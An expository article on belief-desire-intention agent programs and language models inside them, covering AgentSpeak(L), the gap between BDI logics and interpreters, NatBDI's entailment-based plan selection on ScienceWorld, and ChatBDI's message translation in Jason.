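# Language models inside belief-desire-intention agents, and whether the agents' stated beliefs and intentions are real

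## How a BDI agent program works and what would ground its mental states

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that keeps three stores of data. Its beliefs record the current state of the world, its desires (or goals) record what it should bring about, and its intentions are the plans it has adopted and is carrying out. A fixed procedure, the interpreter, repeatedly updates these stores and selects the next action from them. Engineers have built BDI systems for air traffic management, space shuttle diagnosis, telecommunications networks and air-combat simulation. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models inside BDI agents to interpret beliefs, translate messages, write plans or choose what to do.

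Much of the appeal of the BDI design is that a person can read the agent's data stores. But the data labelled "belief" or "intention" explain the agent's behaviour only if they produce it. In a classical BDI program, one can check this from the source code. A language model makes this harder to check, and how much harder depends on where in the agent's cycle it is used.

The scheme goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that beliefs and desires alone cannot explain how people plan. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) explains that, on Bratman's account, an intention is more than a strong desire. It commits the person, resists reconsideration, and narrows what is worth thinking about next. Someone who intends to drive to Amsterdam tomorrow to give a lecture, for example, no longer has reason to study train timetables. People start with a rough plan and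 add detail later. They give up an intention when they achieve it, come to believe it is impossible, or drop a larger intention that it served. They rely on intentions because they don't have time to work out the best course of action afresh at every moment.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, faced the same shortage in the engineering problem of landing aircraft at Sydney airport. An air traffic system needs a lasting record of winds, runways and aircraft, which serves as its beliefs, because no single sensor reading gives the whole picture. It also needs a record of its objectives. The wind can shift while the system is still calculating a landing order. If the system recomputes the order after every gust, it may never act, but if it always carries out its first answer, it will eventually miss its targets. Rao and Georgeff's solution was to store the chosen course of action, which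 is the intention, and reconsider it only after certain changes. In OASIS, the system they describe, the agent that sequences arrivals keeps to its schedule until it believes that all aircraft have landed or no longer believes that the next one can make its assigned time.

Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that a program of this kind does not have to keep beliefs, desires and intentions as separate, identifiable data. They chose to do so because such data are useful when a system must communicate with people or other programs, and because they expected it to make systems easier to build, maintain and verify. They had some evidence on maintenance. When plans replaced FORTRAN rules in an air-combat simulator, the time to change a pilot's tactics fell from two months to less than a day.

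### A plan and one turn of the interpreter

The best-known notation for BDI programs is AgentSpeak(L), a language that Rao introduced in 1996. Bordini and Hübner (2007), in *Jason*, their manual for an interpreter of an extended version, describe an agent as a belief base plus a plan library. The belief base holds simple facts. Each plan in the library has a triggering event, a context condition and a body, written in that order. A small doorkeeping agent, invented here for illustration, could look like this:

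```
locked(door).
has(key).

P1   +bell        : true                          <- !open(door).
P2   +!open(door) : locked(door) & has(key)       <- unlock(door); push(door).
P3   +!open(door) : locked(door) & not has(key)   <- call(porter).
```

The first two lines are the initial beliefs. In the plans, a plus sign marks something newly added and an exclamation mark marks a goal to achieve, so P2 is triggered when the agent acquires the goal of opening the door. The agent may use P2 only if its belief base supports the context condition that the door is locked and the agent has the key. The plan's body is a sequence of two actions. In P3, "not" means only that the belief base contains no such fact, so the program treats an agent that has never checked whether it has a key as not having one.

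Suppose the bell has rung. In the previous cycle the interpreter stored the belief `bell`, adopted P1, and posted the goal `!open(door)` as a new event. The next cycle runs as follows.

| Step | Belief base | Plan library | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive and update beliefs | `bell`, `locked(door)`, `has(key)` | P1, P2, P3 | P1: `!open(door)` |
| Select the event `+!open(door)` and find plans with that trigger | the same three facts | P2 and P3 are relevant | P1: `!open(door)` |
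| Compare context conditions with the beliefs | the same three facts | only P2 is applicable | P1: `!open(door)` |
| Adopt an applicable plan | the same three facts | P1, P2, P3 | P2: `unlock(door); push(door)`, on top of P1 |
| Execute the first item of the top plan | the same three facts | P1, P2, P3 | P2: `push(door)`, on top of P1 |

An intention in AgentSpeak(L) is thus a stack of half-finished plans. During the cycle, selection functions choose which event to handle, which applicable plan to adopt, and which intention to advance when there are several. The language does not define these functions, so the designer must supply them.

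The last row still shows `locked(door)` after the agent has turned the key because the belief changes only through perception, at the start of the next cycle, if the lock has opened. The interpreter then executes `push(door)`, finds P2 empty, and removes it and the goal that called for it without checking for a fact such as `open(door)`. Bordini and Hübner say that an achievement goal states what the agent wants to be true of the world, and add in brackets that in practice such goals "initiate the execution of subplans". On Bratman's account, a person drops an intention because it has succeeded or become hopeless, or because a larger one has gone, whereas the door agent can drop one because the list of steps has run out.

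### The gap between the logic and the program

While some researchers wrote interpreters, they and others also developed logics of belief, desire and intention, and the logics give the same words a different meaning. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, which Meyer and colleagues set out in full, there are many possible worlds, each a branching tree of possible futures. A relation B links a world w at time t to the worlds that are possible as far as the agent can tell. The formula BEL(φ), "the agent believes φ", is true at w and t exactly when φ is true at t in every world that B links to w at that time. Two further relations define goals and intentions in the same way. With suitable conditions on B, belief obeys the axioms that logicians call KD45:

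- BEL(φ) ∧ BEL(φ → ψ) → BEL(ψ), so the agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs;
- BEL(φ) → ¬BEL(¬φ), so its beliefs never contradict each other;
- BEL(φ) → BEL(BEL(φ)) and ¬BEL(φ) → BEL(¬BEL(φ)), so it is never wrong about what it believes.

In the logic, an agent believes every tautology and every consequence of its beliefs, but the door agent holds only three facts and draws no conclusions from them. Its belief base has no entry recording that it believes the door is locked. Matching facts against conditions doesn't keep the facts consistent either. Any consistency comes from the belief revision function, which Bordini and Hübner place outside the AgentSpeak(L) interpreter. Alechina and Logan, in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, describe an agent that can believe a statement and its negation at once when its two temperature sensors disagree.

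Rao and Georgeff's idealised interpreter works on logically closed sets of beliefs, and the proofs it would need are not computable. For practical use, they knowingly restricted it to simple facts about the present, ready-made plans, and stacks. In the logical description of OASIS, every possible wind speed at a waypoint is a separate world. The aircraft agent desires the paths that arrive on time and intends the best of those, judged by criteria such as fuel consumption. The running program does not compare paths this way. Instead, its programmers put only the most fuel-efficient trajectories into the plan library. The preference for fuel efficiency is real, but the programmers applied it beforehand, and no stored desire or intention contains it.

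Alechina and Logan quote Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge, who called possible-worlds semantics "generally ungrounded" because it usually has no precise relationship to any concrete computation. *Engineering AgentSpeak(L)* also starts from the gap between formal models and implemented systems, and presents a formal model of the language meant to narrow it. Alechina and Logan propose a less demanding definition of belief, in which an agent believes p if p is in its belief base. Researchers who verified AgentSpeak programs with a model checker, a tool that searches all possible runs, had also used that definition, and they counted a goal as intended if it appeared in the agent's current or suspended plans.

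Even this modest definition supports proofs. Alechina and Logan describe a vacuum-cleaning agent with two rooms to clean and a battery that needs recharging after each room. A theorem prover showed that if the agent starts in the first room with a charged battery and both goals, it is guaranteed to believe both rooms are clean after three passes through its program. The proof assumes that the agent believes a room is clean after the action `suck`, and does not cover whether the room is actually clean.

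The door interpreter's guarantee is narrower than the logic's, but it is quite solid. If we delete `has(key)` before the interpreter compares context conditions, P2 becomes inapplicable, P3 becomes applicable, and the agent calls the porter. If we delete P3 as well, the agent has no way to pursue the goal. This follows from how the interpreter works, so it holds for every program in the language and needs no experiment. However, the cycle that Bordini and Hübner describe checks a context condition only when it selects a plan, so if the key disappears once P2 is under way, the agent will still try to unlock the door. Adding or deleting a fact that no plan mentions, such as the colour of the door, has no effect. The guarantee also doesn't depend on what the words mean. If a programmer replaced `has(key)` with `q7` throughout, including in the sensors, the agent would behave exactly as before.

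### Input grounding, behavioural grounding and faithful report

Calling an agent's beliefs and intentions "real" can mean several things, and the door agent helps distinguish three of them. The names used for them here are not established terms. All three concern declared states, meaning the beliefs, goals or intentions recorded in the agent's data or shown to a person on a screen. None of them concerns whether a program has experiences.

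A declared belief has input grounding if it is present because the world, or a message, was as the belief describes. The door agent's belief loses this grounding when the lock sensor jams and keeps reporting a locked door. Even if the door happens to be locked, the belief is then correct only by luck. Rao and Georgeff allowed for such failures by speaking of beliefs rather than knowledge, because a program's assumptions about the accuracy of its sensors are sometimes wrong. A careless plan can also break input grounding, since AgentSpeak programs may edit beliefs directly. If a programmer writes "delete `locked(door)`" straight after `unlock(door)`, the belief depends on the attempt to unlock the door rather than on the state of the lock.

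A declared state has behavioural grounding if changing it changes what the agent does in the way its content implies. The doorkeeper's belief about the key passes this test when the agent selects a plan, and it would pass even if the belief were false. Suppose instead that a language model chooses the doorkeeper's actions and its instructions include a list of beliefs. If someone removes the line about the key and the model still proposes unlocking the door, the belief fails the test. This could happen because an earlier message mentioned the key or because doorkeepers in most stories have one.

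Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, explain why this can happen. Older knowledge-based systems had a "Tell" operation, which wrote a fact into an explicit store and so changed all later answers that depended on it. A language model has no such store. If a user tells it that Google has a new chief executive, it can use the statement within that prompt or session, but its underlying representation doesn't change, so the next user doesn't benefit. Retraining comes closest to a real revision, but it is expensive. A hybrid agent does have a store that someone can edit, though the effect of an edit depends on how much of the agent's behaviour relies on the store.

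Faithful report requires that the person at the screen see the state the agent used. Printing the door agent's intention stack achieves this almost automatically. But suppose the designer finds the stack too cryptic and adds a component that describes the agent's activity in plain English, and it writes "I am calling the porter" while P2 is unlocking the door. Only the account is wrong, because the belief about the key came from a working sensor and selected the plan. An interface can also show accurately that the agent acted on `locked(door)` when the sensor behind that belief had jammed.

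### Where a language model can enter

A language model can translate messages between users and the agent. If a visitor types "could you let me in?", the model turns this into a formal request to achieve `open(door)`, which the ordinary interpreter then handles. ChatBDI works roughly this way. Translating incoming messages puts input grounding at risk, and if the model also phrases the replies, faithful report is at risk too.

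A model can also be used one step further in, to decide whether the beliefs support a context condition. The beliefs and conditions may then be English sentences, as they are in NatBDI, and "the front door won't budge" might count as support for "the door is locked". This removes the need for exact matches but weakens the old guarantee, because after someone deletes one sentence, the model may find that another still supports the plan. Wording also matters more, because a language model can distinguish `has(key)` from `q7` by meaning, which the interpreter could not do.

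A model can also write plans. If the library contained no P2, a model could write one in AgentSpeak(L), and the interpreter would run it like any other. The agent would then follow the plan's context condition even if the model had written the wrong one. A model can instead choose the next action, for instance by serving as one of the selection functions that AgentSpeak(L) leaves unspecified. If it picks only among applicable plans, deleting a belief still rules plans out, but the reason for choosing one remaining plan over another lies inside the model. Finally, a model can run the whole cycle, filling in the beliefs, desires and intentions and then producing the action, in which case little of BDI may remain except the headings.

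*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) holds that generative models may propose beliefs and draft plans, but the architecture must adopt, monitor and revise them by explicit rules. Many existing systems do not follow this recommendation.

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers that combine machine learning with BDI or BDI-like agents, 50 of which involve language models. Planning is the subject of 62 papers, 51 of which have a learned model generate plans, and belief representation is the subject of 46, with some overlap. Only seven papers deal with belief revision, three with intention filtering (deciding which goals the agent commits to), and none with option generation (working out which goals are open to the agent). According to Agiollo and Omicini, these steps are neglected because they require outputs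 that someone can check, and most learned models are black boxes.

According to the survey, learned representations of intentions are mostly implicit and lack transparency, which prevents anyone from validating what the agent intends. Of the 17 systems in its table, ten hold intentions as numerical vectors, five as ordinary language and two as probabilities. None uses the symbolic form of an AgentSpeak program. The survey includes systems not described as BDI agents if their parts can be mapped onto the BDI scheme, so the figures describe learning agents seen through BDI categories more than language models added to working BDI interpreters. A person can read the intentions in the five systems that use ordinary language, but the text may still have little to do with the agent's next action.

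The survey takes its outlook from *The Cognitive Hourglass* (Ricci, Mariani and colleagues, 2024), a short paper in the "blue sky ideas" track of AAMAS, a leading conference on multi-agent systems. Ricci and colleagues object to what they call eliminativism, the habit of discarding higher-level concepts once the lower-level machinery works. They point out that chemists kept the laws of bonding after physics explained them. People who build and use agents think in goals, plans and beliefs, whereas the machinery of language models responds to prompts and examples. Ricci and colleagues want a narrow layer of shared concepts between the two, like the neck of an hourglass. This layer would carry wishes, plans for fulfilling them, constraints, facts, and explanations of why the system answered as it did. They suggest "generative BDI architectures" as one way to build agents that fit this design.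 These architectures keep the BDI model and its reasoning cycle but use generative AI in key steps and to help manage beliefs, goals and intentions.

They did not build one. They leave open how to make the neck and how to map its concepts onto the technology below. The mapping matters a good deal because an agent's stated plan belongs in an account of the agent only if it governs what the agent does, just as chemists can keep the laws of bonding because molecules obey them. A system could offer every concept on Ricci and colleagues' list without meeting that condition. Explanations are the most at risk of failing it, because a language model can produce a plausible one for nearly any action.

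Researchers who build multi-agent systems also consider the matter unsettled. At a 2025 workshop on engineering such systems, participants voted on the field's open challenges. Modelling the environment came first with eight votes, explainability came second with seven, and turning natural language into formal representations got three. Rodriguez, Bairy and colleagues warn in their report on the session, *Engineering the Next Generation of Multi-Agent Systems*, that more capable components such as language models do not by themselves fix engineering deficits and may amplify them. The voters were a small, self-selected group, and most had a professional interest in the older methods.

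A hybrid could give language-model agents beliefs that someone can delete and intentions that someone can read before the agent acts on them, both of which these agents otherwise lack. But the old gap could also reappear if the interpreter stores sentences labeled as beliefs and intentions while the model's choices depend on something else. The outcome may well differ between systems, and even between the beliefs and intentions of a single agent.

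## NatBDI: deciding with an entailment model whether beliefs support a plan

The doorkeeper can use a belief only if it matches a plan's context condition symbol for symbol. *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024) removes this restriction with a system called NatBDI. Its beliefs, goals and plans are English sentences, and a small language model determines whether the beliefs support a plan's condition. The rest of the interpreter cycle is conventional. Ichida and colleagues wanted people to be able to write plans without knowing an agent programming language, and to be able to scrutinise the agent's mental states.

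### Beliefs and plans in English

NatBDI runs in ScienceWorld (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), a text simulation of elementary-school science experiments built to test agents. The simulated world has ten connected locations, up to 200 types of object and simplified physics in which metal pots conduct heat and ceramic ones insulate. At each step, the agent issues a text command and receives a description of the room, what it is carrying and the effect of its last command.

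NatBDI splits this description into sentences and stores each one as a belief. After the next command, it replaces the whole belief base with the new sentences. Ichida and colleagues chose to overwrite because ScienceWorld describes the current state in full each time, so an old sentence could only contradict the new ones. Input grounding is about as good as it can get, since each belief comes straight from the simulator and no model paraphrases it. But the agent has no memory. The description covers only the current location, so once the agent leaves the kitchen, it no longer believes that the kitchen contains a cupboard.

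Plans follow a fixed template. The doorkeeper's P2 would look like this:

```
IF your task is to open the door
CONSIDERING the door is locked
    AND you have the key
THEN:
unlock the door,
push the door
```

The lines after CONSIDERING are the context condition. In the body, a line that begins with PLAN TO posts a subgoal, and every other line goes to the environment as a command. One plan in the paper fetches a metal pot. If the agent is in the kitchen and sees a closed cupboard, it opens the cupboard and takes the pot. The agent has no belief that the pot is in the cupboard. The plan's author knew where it was and built that knowledge into the plan, much as the OASIS programmers built their preference for fuel efficiency into the plan library.

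### The entailment rule

NatBDI checks a context condition using natural language inference (NLI), the task of classifying whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which is labelled "neutral". Entailment is looser here than in logic, and means that someone who read the premise would probably accept the hypothesis. For example, if several airlines in a poll saw their costs grow, an NLI model should infer that some companies in the poll reported higher costs, even though a company can see an increase without reporting it.

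Let B be the set of beliefs and C the set of sentences in a plan's context condition. NatBDI classifies every pair, with the belief as premise, and treats the plan as applicable under this rule:

B ⊨ C exactly when, for every c in C, there is at least one b in B that entails c.

Ichida and colleagues illustrate the rule with two beliefs and the two conditions of the plan for fetching the pot:

| Condition | Belief: "this room is called the kitchen" | Belief: "you see a cupboard, the cupboard door is closed" | Any support? |
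|---|---|---|---|
| "you are in the kitchen" | true | false | true |
| "you see a closed cupboard" | false | true | true |

NatBDI first combines the values in each row with "or", so one supporting belief is enough to make the row true. It then combines the rows with "and". Both rows are true, so the plan is applicable.

A person can print this table and see which belief supported which condition. That is an advantage over giving a language model a list of beliefs and asking for an action. If someone deletes the belief about the kitchen, the first row becomes false and the agent can no longer select the plan. Once the classifier has filled in the table, beliefs govern plan selection as strictly as in the door agent.

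### What the rule cannot infer

The rule tests each belief alone. Suppose a plan requires that "the water is getting hotter", and the belief base contains "the pot of water is on the stove" and "the stove is turned on". These beliefs support the condition only together, so even a perfect classifier returns false for each, and the agent cannot use the plan. The kitchen example avoids this problem because its second belief states two facts in one sentence, that there is a cupboard and that its door is closed. So what the agent can infer depends partly on how the program divides the text into beliefs.

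A programmer can often get round this by listing the two facts as separate conditions in the plan, but not when both must be about the same object. An AgentSpeak plan can require `carrying(X) & metal(X)`, where X stands for one object. The NatBDI conditions "you are carrying a cup" and "there is a metal cup" would also hold if the agent were carrying a wooden cup and a metal one were nearby. Joining all the beliefs into one long premise would let the model combine them, but NatBDI's classifiers were trained on pairs of single sentences, and there would no longer be a table of supporting beliefs.

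A second limit is that NatBDI counts both "contradiction" and "neutral" as a failure to entail, because the interpreter needs a yes or a no. Suppose the belief base contains both the belief that the cupboard door is closed and the belief that it is open. The first belief supports a plan that requires a closed cupboard. The second contradicts that plan's condition, but the interpreter treats it as irrelevant. A plan that requires an open cupboard passes as well, so the agent could adopt either plan without detecting that its beliefs conflict. NatBDI also never compares two beliefs with each other.

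Overwriting old beliefs makes such conflicts unlikely in ScienceWorld, where a single simulator generates every sentence. It would not protect an agent whose two sensors disagree, and NatBDI would lose this protection if it kept older beliefs, as Ichida and colleagues propose for future work. Agiollo and Omicini list NatBDI among the seven works on belief revision in their survey, and observe that most of them convert sensor output into beliefs and overlook conflict resolution.

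Ichida and colleagues describe the merging of labels as a closed-world assumption: the agent treats whatever it cannot establish as false. In AgentSpeak, which makes a similar assumption, the doorkeeper's P3 applies when the belief base lacks `has(key)`. NatBDI's template, however, has no operator for a missing belief, so the plan's author would have to write "you do not have the key", and some belief would have to entail that sentence. If the observation doesn't mention keys, neither "you have the key" nor "you do not have the key" is entailed, so the doorkeeper doesn't unlock the door or call the porter.

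A new belief can never make an applicable plan inapplicable, because NatBDI classifies each pair of belief and condition separately. An extra belief can add support for a condition but cannot remove any. If a plan requires only that "you see a stove", adding the belief "the stove is broken" does not stop the agent from using the plan. To prevent this, whoever writes the plan has to foresee the problem and require a working stove, and the simulator has to supply a sentence entailing that the stove works.

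### Results on two ScienceWorld tasks

Ichida and colleagues tested the agent on an easy task and a hard one. In the find task, the agent must pick up a non-living object and put it in a specified container. In the melt task, it must locate a substance, put it in a suitable vessel and find a device that can melt it. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for intermediate steps. The researchers varied the number of plans in the library. When no plan applied or a plan failed, a policy trained by reinforcement learning chose the commands for up to 50 steps.

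| Task | Plans | Total score | Score from plans | Score from learned policy | Commands from plans | Commands from learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 0 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 50.00 |
| Find | 8 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 3.33 | 38.00 |
| Find | 15 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 6.25 | 24.00 |
| Find | 30 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 9.19 | 4.00 |
| Melt | 0 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 50.00 |
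| Melt | 4 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 5.11 | 44.44 |
| Melt | 7 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 10.89 | 33.33 |
| Melt | 13 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 20.89 | 16.67 |

The figures are averages over 75 variations of the find task and only nine of the melt task. The learned policy's 0.66 on find is less impressive than it looks, because ScienceWorld awards half the score for picking up a non-living object, and most of its objects are non-living. The policy's 0.03 on melt came from random moves that took the agent to the right room.

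The improvement is large, but much of it comes from the plans. The researchers based them on step-by-step solutions that came with ScienceWorld, and generated the navigation plans by searching for nearly optimal routes. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier can usually select the right piece of a ready-made solution at the right moment. How much entailment adds to an ordinary BDI program is still unknown, because the researchers didn't compare NatBDI with an agent that had the same plans but matched their conditions by keywords or symbols.

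Even the full library did not cover every case. In some variations of the melt task, for example, the stove is broken, so the agent needs another way to heat the substance. Ichida and colleagues had hoped the learned policy would help in such cases, but it was too weak.

### The same beliefs under different classifiers

The most informative experiment about grounding kept the full plan library and changed only the NLI model. All three models were trained on MultiNLI, a standard dataset of labelled sentence pairs.

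| Classifier | Parameters | Accuracy on MultiNLI | Find score | Melt score | Errors per run, find | Errors per run, melt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 22 million | 82.2% | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 84.6% | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.8% | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

A difference of less than nine percentage points on the benchmark came with a nearly threefold difference in the melt score. Plans call other plans, and if the agent cannot find an applicable plan for one subgoal, it never reaches the subgoals that follow. With RoBERTa-large, the agent used an average of 5.67 plans per run on melt and 2.84 on find. If each selection succeeded independently 90% of the time, a chain of six would succeed 53% of the time, compared with 30% if each selection succeeded 82% of the time. Real errors may not be independent,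 but small differences in accuracy can compound quickly over a chain of plans.

Nothing in the agent's data would have explained the change in score. The plans were the same under all three models, and an agent in the same kitchen would have had the same sentences in its belief base. But "you see a cupboard, the cupboard door is closed" might let the agent use a plan under RoBERTa-large and have no effect under MiniLM. A belief's effect in NatBDI therefore depends on the classifier as well as the sentence. In the door agent, by contrast, anyone who knows the matching rule can work out the effect of `locked(door)` from the program.

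The classifiers can also miss an entailment, in which case the agent may find no plan and stop early, or accept a false one, in which case it may adopt an irrelevant plan. Ichida and colleagues describe both errors but do not count them separately. A false entailment is worse for someone trying to understand the agent, because the display then shows a belief as supporting a plan when it does not.

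NLI models are known to exploit shared words instead of meaning, so Ichida and colleagues measured word overlap in the pairs that the models accepted. With RoBERTa-large, the average was 0.40 words on the "find" task and 1.21 on the "melt" task, while the conditions averaged between four and five and a half words. Such low overlap would suggest that the model was not simply matching words, but the evidence is weak because the paper defines the measure first as the number of words the two sentences share and then as the number of words in the belief that the condition lacks. A better test would change one important word, such as "closed" to "open", and check whether the label changed.

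### Commands from the learned policy

When the agent has no usable plan, a policy called a Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN) chooses a command. It represents the observation and each valid command as separate vectors, then picks the command that best fits the observation and has the highest expected reward. NatBDI turns this command into a single-action plan and adds the plan to the agent's intentions.

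Such an intention would look like any other on a screen. If it read "go to the hallway", the agent would go to the hallway, so the report would be accurate. But no context condition would explain why the agent was going there, and no later steps would show what the agent intended to do next. Such an intention also lacks the commitment that Bratman described, because it expires after a single command. The policy takes the beliefs as input, so editing one might change the command, but nothing a person can read shows whether the change would follow from what the belief says.

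With eight plans on the find task, the policy issued about 92% of all commands. With the full library, it still issued 30% on find and 44% on melt, but contributed nothing to either score. The policy apparently used all 50 steps allowed in each run where the plans failed. On melt, a third of the runs failed, and the average of 16.67 policy commands per run is a third of that limit. On find, 8% of the runs failed, and the average was also 8% of the limit.

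More training made no discernible difference on melt, and on find the policy eventually began to overfit and its performance fell. Ichida and colleagues expected better reinforcement learning to provide a better fallback, and for find, the easy task, it has. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter language model that was trained on five variants of find and then scored the maximum, 100, on 20 variants it had not seen. The paper does not include melt, but on the closest task, measuring the melting point of a known substance, the model averaged 27.6 on a scale from −100 to 100.

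A fallback of that quality would have raised NatBDI's scores with small plan libraries, but it would not have made the agent easier to understand. Developers would have less reason to write plans, and more of the agent's successes would come from the fallback, whose actions come without readable reasons. NatBDI could at least label each intention as coming from a plan or from the fallback, since its scoring already separates the two.

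### How far the mental states are open to scrutiny

Ichida and colleagues argue that simple English beliefs help people scrutinise the agent's mental state and understand its behaviour. They did not test this with people, for example by asking readers to predict the next action from the displayed beliefs. Their argument is based on the architecture, and it is strongest for intentions from the plan library, because the interpreter sends each action line to the environment as written. A person who reads "open the cupboard" is reading the exact command that the environment receives.

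The case is weaker for the link between beliefs and plans, and plain English may make that link seem clearer than it is. Someone who sees the belief "the front door won't budge" beside the condition "the door is locked" will judge whether one supports the other, and may assume that the agent reached the same conclusion. Symbols such as `locked(door)` are less likely to cause this mistake, because a programmer expects them to match literally. Showing the classifier's table alongside the beliefs would reveal what the agent concluded, but not why, or how the model would classify a slightly different sentence.

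### Later systems

The classifiers in these experiments are outdated. The largest is about a twentieth the size of the 7-billion-parameter model that mastered the find task, which is itself small by current standards. Their error rates are therefore a poor guide to what an entailment-based agent could do today. A better model would make fewer mistakes about kitchen cupboards, but the interpreter's rule would still prevent two beliefs from jointly supporting a condition and keep contradictions between them from being exposed.

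*Instructing BDI Agents with Natural Language* (2026), a project proposal from the University of Manchester, proposes to reproduce NatBDI inside an established BDI platform such as Jason and test it on more ScienceWorld tasks. If time allows, the project would also have the agent ask a person what to do when it has no suitable plan, and add the answer to its plan library. These answers would replace some of the opaque commands with instructions that people can read and correct.

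*Natural Language PDDL (NL-PDDL) for Open-world Goal-oriented Commonsense Regression Planning* (Liu, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) uses entailment outside BDI, in a planner that works backwards from a goal. PDDL is the standard notation for classical planning problems. A classical planner cannot tell that an action described as "toast the bread" would achieve the goal "heat the bread". NL-PDDL keeps the structure of a classical planner but has its contents in natural language, and it uses commonsense entailment to recognise such matches. It also works out what the agent needs to observe before it can act, which NatBDI leaves to whoever writes the plans. NL-PDDL substantially outperformed existing methods in a block-stacking domain and in ALFWorld, a simulated household, with both text and images.

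The most direct BDI successor to NatBDI no longer uses pairwise entailment. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, object that NatBDI depends on human-written plans and that each plan is tied to particular objects, so a plan for fetching a metal pot cannot be used to fetch a glass cup. Their agent generates plans with slots for such details. To choose a plan, it gives a language model its current intention, its abstract beliefs, the names of its concrete beliefs and the entire plan library in a single prompt, and asks for a plan that fits. No entailment classifier is involved, although the paper describes the agent's beliefs as suited to "NLI plan matching". The model can combine several beliefs, which NatBDI's rule prevents. But the agent no longer produces a table of which belief supported which condition, so deleting a belief does not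 necessarily rule out a plan that depended on it.

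## ChatBDI: translating human messages into an agent's beliefs and goals

ChatBDI uses a language model only to translate between people and agents. The ordinary interpreter still decides which plan fits the agent's beliefs, whereas NatBDI and the agent that Lawton and colleagues built use a model for that decision. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando built ChatBDI for agents written in Jason (*Let Me Talk to You!*, 2025). When a person types a sentence, the model turns it into a formal message, and the agent handles it as if another agent had sent it. The agent replies with a formal message, which the model translates into English. In some other dialogue systems, the model may answer by itself.

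Gatti and colleagues did not modify the BDI reasoning cycle, and in their algorithms the language model only rewords messages and plans. Bădică and colleagues' survey wrongly describes the model as ChatBDI's core "reasoning engine", which updates the agent's beliefs and selects its intentions. The model can change an agent's beliefs only through messages in the agent's inbox, as any other sender can. Plan selection therefore works as it does in the door agent, and deleting a belief that a plan requires still rules the plan out. The weak point is input grounding, because the agent may come to believe something that nobody told it.

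### What a message does to an agent

Jason's messages follow KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, a message format for software agents from the 1990s. Each message has a sender, a receiver, some content and a performative, which fixes what the receiver does with the content:

- `tell` adds the content to the receiver's beliefs.
- `achieve` gives the receiver the content as a goal.
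- `askOne` requests one belief that matches the content, and `askAll` requests all of them.
- `tellHow` gives the receiver a new plan, and `askHow` requests one of its plans.

The same content can thus have different effects. The doorkeeper tries to open the door if a visitor's message reaches it as `achieve open(door)`, but comes to believe that the door is already open if the message arrives as `tell open(door)`.

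Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, gave these messages a precise meaning for AgentSpeak. In their version of the language, every belief carries a note of its sources. A source can be another agent's name, `percept` for something the agent perceived, or `self` for a note the agent made while executing a plan. A condition in a plan can demand particular sources. If B is the belief base, p a condition and S the set of sources it names, then:

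B ⊨ p[S] exactly when B contains a belief q[T] such that p matches q and S ⊆ T.

A plan for rescuing a drowning person can therefore require that the agent itself saw the person, and another plan can require reports from two witnesses. If the condition names no source, S is empty and a matching belief from any source satisfies the condition. The programmer also supplies a social acceptance function, which determines whether the agent accepts a given message from a given sender.

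### From a typed sentence to a stored belief

To translate a sentence into terms an agent can use, ChatBDI needs to know which symbols the agent's program contains. An interpreter agent called ChatBDInt gets these by sending every other agent three new plans through `tellHow`. The first makes the agent send back its vocabulary, which consists of its current beliefs, the triggering events of its plans and the facts that its context conditions mention. The doorkeeper would send `locked(door)`, `has(key)`, `bell` and `open(door)`. The second plan makes the agent send its plan library, and the third makes it notify ChatBDInt when it cannot process a message. Nobody has to edit the agent's source code, but Gatti and colleagues acknowledge that installing plans in a running agent raises security concerns in sensitive settings.

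In their worked example, a man called Giacomo writes to an agent called Maria that there is a bid of 255 euros for a flight from Paris to Athens on December 15. ChatBDInt first asks Maria for her vocabulary, which includes an earlier belief, `bid(flight, april, 11, london, madrid, 320)`. It then looks for the literal (a single fact-like expression) that is closest in meaning to Giacomo's sentence. For this it uses an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If m is the message, L the agent's vocabulary, e the embedding and d the cosine distance between two embeddings, ChatBDInt selects

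l* = the l in L with the smallest d(e(m), e(l)), provided that d(e(m), e(l*)) < τ,

where τ is a fixed threshold. If no literal is close enough, the user sees a reply that the message was not understood.

Here the earlier bid is close enough. The language model receives it along with the sentence, chooses the performative `tell`, and changes the details to match what Giacomo wrote. ChatBDInt sends the result to Maria, whose interpreter stores this belief:

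```
bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)[source(giacomo)]
```

The old bid serves as a template. It shows the model that Maria's word for this is `bid`, that it takes six arguments in a certain order, and that names are in lower case. Without it, the model might have written `offer(paris, athens, 255)`, a fair translation but useless to Maria if none of her plans mention offers.

### How a translation error becomes a belief

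If the model writes 155 instead of 255, the message is still well formed, so Maria stores it and any plan that reacts to bids will use the wrong price. The recorded source is also wrong, since Giacomo never said 155. The short paper that introduced the system, *ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025), explains that ChatBDInt passes on each translated message as if it came from the human. The stored belief doesn't record that a model wrote the message, so a programmer who inspected Maria's beliefs would have reason to blame Giacomo. A plan that requires two witnesses would also be less safe than its author supposed, because the same model could misread both in the same way.

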